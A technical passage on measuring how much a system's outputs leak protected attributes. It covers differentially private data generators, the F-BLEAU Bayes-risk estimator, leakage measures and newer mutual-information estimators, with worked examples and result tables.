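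The differentially private generators did not measurably memorise individual records. In the comparison of ethnic groups, each group's score under MST was within a factor of about 1.5 of the average. The same privacy protection reduces accuracy for small groups, as described earlier.

These benefits depend on a correct implementation. Stadler and colleagues found that existing software for two popular differentially private generators violated the guarantee and left some records vulnerable. Lautraite and colleagues reject the claim that Simulant offers a similar guarantee, because it chooses a person's neighbours without noise and then multiplies their values by a random factor, which leaves zeros unchanged.

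## How far a trained attacker can fall short: the F-BLEAU estimator

An attacker's score is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. Security researchers have the same problem when they test whether a program's running time reveals a secret key. They can run the program many times and record how long it takes, but they rarely know the underlying probabilities. F-BLEAU, a tool built by Cherubin and colleagues, estimates the best possible attacker's error from such records. In a fairness audit, the secret is the protected attribute, and the output is whatever the attacker sees, such as a label, a score or a caption.

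### The error an analyst wants to know

The target is the Bayes risk, R*, the error of the best possible attacker. The baseline is the error of an attacker who always names the largest group:

R₀ = 1 − maxₐ P(A = a)

Three common measures of leakage combine these two numbers:

- additive leakage = R₀ − R*
- multiplicative leakage = (1 − R*) / (1 − R₀)
- min-entropy leakage = log₂[(1 − R*) / (1 − R₀)]

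If two groups are equally large and caseworkers flag 60% of one and 20% of the other, the best attacker who sees the flag guesses a person's group correctly 70% of the time, and a blind guesser does so 50% of the time. Additive leakage is then 20 points, multiplicative leakage is 1.4, and min-entropy leakage is 0.49 bits. The group shares give R₀ directly, so the hard part is estimating R*.

Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. The first comes from random variation in the test sample, and a formula limits it for any distribution. With 1,000 held-out people, the measured accuracy is within 4.4 percentage points of the attacker's true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The second part is the gap between the trained attacker and the best possible one. Their limit on this gap compares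 the attacker only with the best rule in a class chosen beforehand, such as neural networks of one design. If every rule in the class performs poorly, the limit gives no information about R*.

### Counting how often each output occurs

The oldest method, *frequency counting*, tallies how often each output occurs with each group. The attacker guesses the group seen most often with that output. For an output that never occurred in the training data, it guesses the largest group overall. This works well for a yes-or-no flag, because a few hundred files contain plenty of examples of both answers.

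It fails when outputs can take many values. Cherubin and colleagues give a rough formula for the expected error after n examples, assuming that all K possible outputs are equally common:

error ≈ R* × (1 − u) + R₀ × u, where u = (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

Here u is the chance that a given output is missing from the training data. For example, a model might give each applicant one of 10,000 possible scores, with two equally large groups and a Bayes risk of 10%. With 1,000 training examples, u is 90%, and the error is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 46%. An auditor would report 54% accuracy when 90% was possible. With 10,000 examples, the accuracy would be about 75%, and with 50,000 it would be close to 90%. These figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that seeing an output once is enough to learn the best guess for it. If scores are continuous, exact matches almost never occur, so counting doesn't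 work.

### Guessing from similar outputs

F-BLEAU adds attackers that learn from outputs close to the new one. A *nearest-neighbour* rule finds the most similar output in the training data and copies its group. A *k-nearest-neighbour* rule chooses the most common group among the k most similar outputs.

Suppose the training data has four majority members, with scores of 0.10, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.74, and three minority members, with scores of 0.68, 0.71 and 0.79. A new person scores 0.73. That score does not appear in the training data, so frequency counting defaults to the larger group and predicts "majority". The nearest neighbour, at 0.74, is in the majority, so using it alone also gives "majority". But the next two nearest, at 0.71 and 0.68, are in the minority, so a vote among the three nearest gives "minority".

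A rule is *universally consistent* if its error approaches the Bayes risk as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. Frequency counting and the single-neighbour rule have this property when the number of possible outputs is finite. For continuous outputs, the number of neighbours, k, has to grow with the sample while becoming an ever smaller share of it. Using more neighbours averages out chance, and keeping them a shrinking share of the sample ensures they stay close to the new case. Cherubin and colleagues set k to the natural logarithm of the sample size, which gives about 7 neighbours for 1,000 examples and 11 for 75,000.

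A single neighbour is not enough for continuous outputs because its own group is partly a matter of chance. If 80% of the people around every score belong to one group, the best attacker errs 20% of the time. A single-neighbour attacker errs whenever the new person and the neighbour differ, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. This error is still useful, because with two groups and unlimited data

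R* ≥ ½ × (1 − √(1 − 2 × single-neighbour error))

An error of 32% gives R* ≥ 20%, so no attacker could be right more than 80% of the time. An auditor would need such a ceiling on leakage to guarantee a minimum amplification. But the inequality holds only in the limit of infinite sample size, and an auditor can't be sure that a finite sample is close to that limit.

### Why no sample size is always enough

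Universal consistency does not bound how much data an estimator needs. Cherubin and colleagues draw on the *no-free-lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Under this theorem, every learning rule, including random guessing, has the same expected error on outputs absent from its training data when averaged over all possible distributions. So for any two rules, each outperforms the other on some distributions, and no estimator converges fastest on all of them.

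An audit can find no leak even when the data reveal the protected attribute completely. In an extreme case, every file carries one of 100 million equally common reference codes, and a coin toss has assigned each code to one of two ethnic groups. The code reveals ethnicity perfectly, so the Bayes risk R* is zero. An auditor with 1,000 files has seen at most 1,000 codes, and no rule can beat a coin toss on the rest, so the attacker's accuracy will be about 50%. If ethnicity were unrelated to the codes, R* would be 50%, but the 1,000 files would very probably look the same, with no code repeated and the groups in random order. Any estimate of R* must therefore be wrong by about 25 points or more in at least one of the two cases.

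The attacker would still score 50% after training on 10,000 files, so it would not help here to train on more data and watch for the score to level off, though that is a sensible check.

Real data is seldom this extreme, since people with similar records often belong to the same group. A finding of zero leakage depends on such patterns existing and on the attacker being able to use them. For example, Leininger and colleagues reported near-chance accuracy for ethnicity, but their attackers counted only single words, so phrases could still have revealed ethnicity.

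### Tests with a known answer

Cherubin and colleagues first tested the estimators on simulated systems for which they could calculate R*. The table shows how many examples each method needed to come within 5% of R*, or within 5 points where R* was close to zero. Each system has 10,000 possible outputs. The first three have 100 equally likely secrets and the last has two. The final column gives the result for the better of two choices of k.

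| System | Frequency counting | Single neighbour | k neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| Heavier noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| Noise with two peaks | 44,715 | 568 | 754 |
| Neighbours always differ | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

Neighbours reduced the number of examples about a hundredfold when similar outputs usually came from the same secret. They helped much less when heavier noise mixed the secrets together. In the last system, Cherubin and colleagues arranged the outputs so that adjacent ones always came from different secrets, which made similarity misleading. With 10,000 examples, frequency counting there has an expected error of 18%, and the single-neighbour rule 32%. (The formula printed in the paper gives 47% for the latter because it counts some cases twice. The corrected formula matches the simulation.)

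The 5% criterion can be too lenient when little information leaks. In another simulation, with 100 secrets and randomly chosen probabilities, R* was 97.9% and blind guessing had an error of 99%. Every method came within 5% of R* after five examples, but an estimate of no leakage would also have met the criterion. The best attacker was right about twice as often as a blind guesser, 2.1% of the time compared with 1%.

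The main test on real data used check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. The secret was which of 400 squares in San Francisco a person was in, and the output was a noisy location on a grid of 115,600 cells. Cherubin and colleagues used three quarters of their 100,000 examples for training and compared F-BLEAU with leakiEst, an older tool based on frequency counting. They reported min-entropy leakage, which the table converts into the best attacker's accuracy in percent.

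| Noise | True value | F-BLEAU | leakiEst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 34.3 | 31.4 | 51.9 |
| Medium | 54.4 | 52.7 | 63.4 |
| Light | 69.2 | 68.6 | 74.6 |

F-BLEAU came within 3 points each time. With continuous noise, it fell short by 1.6 to 4.1 points. LeakiEst overestimated leakage, probably because many cells occurred only once in the data, which makes them look perfectly informative. When a different privacy method produced only a few distinct locations, the two tools were about equally accurate.

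The shortfall grew with the noise. If attackers on image labels behave the same way, the attacker given Wang and colleagues' randomly damaged labels may fall further short than the attacker given the model's outputs, which would make leakage amplification look too large.

A smaller test involved European passports. Their chips had once responded to a replayed message at slightly different speeds, which allowed someone to track the holder. A proposed fix padded the response times. LeakiEst found no evidence of leakage for two of the four padded passports, while F-BLEAU estimated that an attacker could identify them with 51% and 54% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Cherubin and colleagues say this demonstrates that an attack exists. But the dataset had only about 1,000 examples, and even if all of them had been used as test cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points. The 51% is therefore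 no evidence of leakage, and the 54% is weak evidence. F-BLEAU doesn't give confidence intervals, which would have shown this.

### One guess or many questions

Mutual information can rank two releases differently from the Bayes risk because it corresponds to a different attacker. Suppose equal numbers of people were born in each of 16 countries, so country of birth has an entropy of 4 bits. One release names the country for a quarter of the people and reveals nothing about the rest. Another reveals which of two sets of eight countries each person comes from.

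| | Names the country for a quarter | Halves the list for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Yes-or-no questions still needed, on average | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy of a single guess | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 2.25 bits | 1 bit |

An attacker who can keep asking whether the country is in a given set gains equally from both releases, but one with a single guess does more than twice as well with the release that names some countries as with the other. An employer who screens each applicant once is like the attacker with a single guess.

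Romanelli and colleagues model other attackers with a *gain function*, g(w, a), the reward for guess w when the truth is a. The reward might be 1 if the true group is among three guesses, or it might depend on how close a guessed location is. They convert each problem into an ordinary classification task, so any universally consistent rule can estimate the result. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) notes that *information content* also fits this scheme, as a logarithmic penalty, and *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (2026) extends this interpretation to a wider family of information measures. These two papers clarify what each measure means but do not make the measures easier to estimate.

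### What neural lower bounds assume

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates mutual information with a neural network f that scores pairs of attribute and output. For any bounded f,

I(A; Y) ≥ E[f(A, Y)] − ln E[exp f(A′, Y)]

The first average is over real pairs. In the second, A′ is the attribute of another person drawn at random. Training raises the right-hand side as far as it can. The result is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits.

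The inequality concerns averages over the whole population, and a sample can violate it. For example, the captions in a sample with equal numbers of men and women might all be different and carry no information about gender. A network could memorise every real pair and give each one a very high score. A random pair joins one person's caption with another person's gender, so half of the random pairs would match a real one. The estimate would then approach ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, which is the value for captions that reveal gender completely. The analyst therefore has to score the network on held-out people, as with an ordinary attacker.

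McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They also proved that no lower bound valid for every distribution with 99% confidence is likely to exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, where N is the number of samples. This limit is a serious obstacle when variables share hundreds of bits, but it hardly matters for protected attributes. With 1,000 people the limit is 27 bits, while an attribute with two groups can leak at most 1 bit.

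For an attribute with few groups, the analyst can compute a simpler bound by training an attacker to output probabilities, measuring its log-loss on held-out people and subtracting that from the attribute's entropy. In the benefits office, ethnicity has an entropy of 0.722 bits and the flags carry 0.084 bits about it. An attacker that assigns a 50% chance of minority membership to flagged people and 10% to the others has a log-loss of 0.643, which gives a bound of 0.079 bits. If it assigns 90% to flagged people instead, the bound drops to −0.19 bits. *ML-PWS* (2025), which uses a related bound for time series, explains that a negative value means the model's errors outweigh the true information. It indicates a poor attacker and is not evidence of privacy. Gupta and colleagues also estimate mutual information from a classifier's log-loss and accuracy, and add statistical tests for whether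 anything leaks.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) measured how many samples it takes to estimate the Bayes risk in practice. It simulated two-group problems with a known Bayes risk, 2,500 times per scenario. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall, but needed at least 1,000 samples per group to bring the 95% range under 5%. With only four features, they needed 2,500 per group. Other methods did better as features were added but never reached that target. A résumé has thousands of features, so these results offer little reassurance about attackers that work on text.

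A different approach avoids comparing outputs altogether. If η is the probability that a person with a given output belongs to the minority, then

R* = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

An analyst who knew η for 1,000 outputs could average these minimums and be within about 2 points of R*, with 95% confidence, however complex the outputs were. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies what happens when η is estimated, for example by averaging several labels for the same item. The estimated risk then tends to be too low, which exaggerates leakage. If each item has two labels, each decided by a coin toss, the labels agree half the time, so the estimated risk averages 25% when the true risk is 50%. More labels reduce this bias. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the paper tightens the proven limit on the bias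 from 0.557 to 0.00276.

This is a large improvement, but few audits could use it, because it requires many people with exactly the same caption or résumé. Human guesses about a person's gender are no substitute. The attacker's own probabilities aren't a safe substitute either, even if they are *calibrated*, meaning that 30% of the people given a probability of 30% do belong to the minority. In the benefits office, an attacker who gives everyone a probability of 20% is perfectly calibrated, but would put the Bayes risk at 20% even if the files revealed everyone's ethnicity. Ushio and colleagues prove that a standard correction, isotonic calibration, corrects this error as the sample grows if the original probabilities rank people in the right order, which an auditor usually can't check.

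Newer estimators of mutual information provide better measures of their own uncertainty. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a network on many simulated datasets to predict mutual information directly from a sample. The network's estimates were mostly better than those of classical methods, even on kinds of distribution absent from its training, and its intervals were more reliable than those from resampling the data. These results may not carry over to an auditor's data, which may resemble none of the distributions tested. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) adds consistency checks, bias correction and confidence intervals to neural estimators, and flags results that look unreliable. The method worked with as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, provided that a few hidden factors accounted for the dependence.

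The no-free-lunch result applies to both methods. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (July 2026) compared estimators and found none that worked in every setting. Neural estimators often needed the data to be compressed first. Nearest-neighbour methods were still the best choice for small samples with few dimensions and little shared information, but they failed on complex, high-dimensional data.
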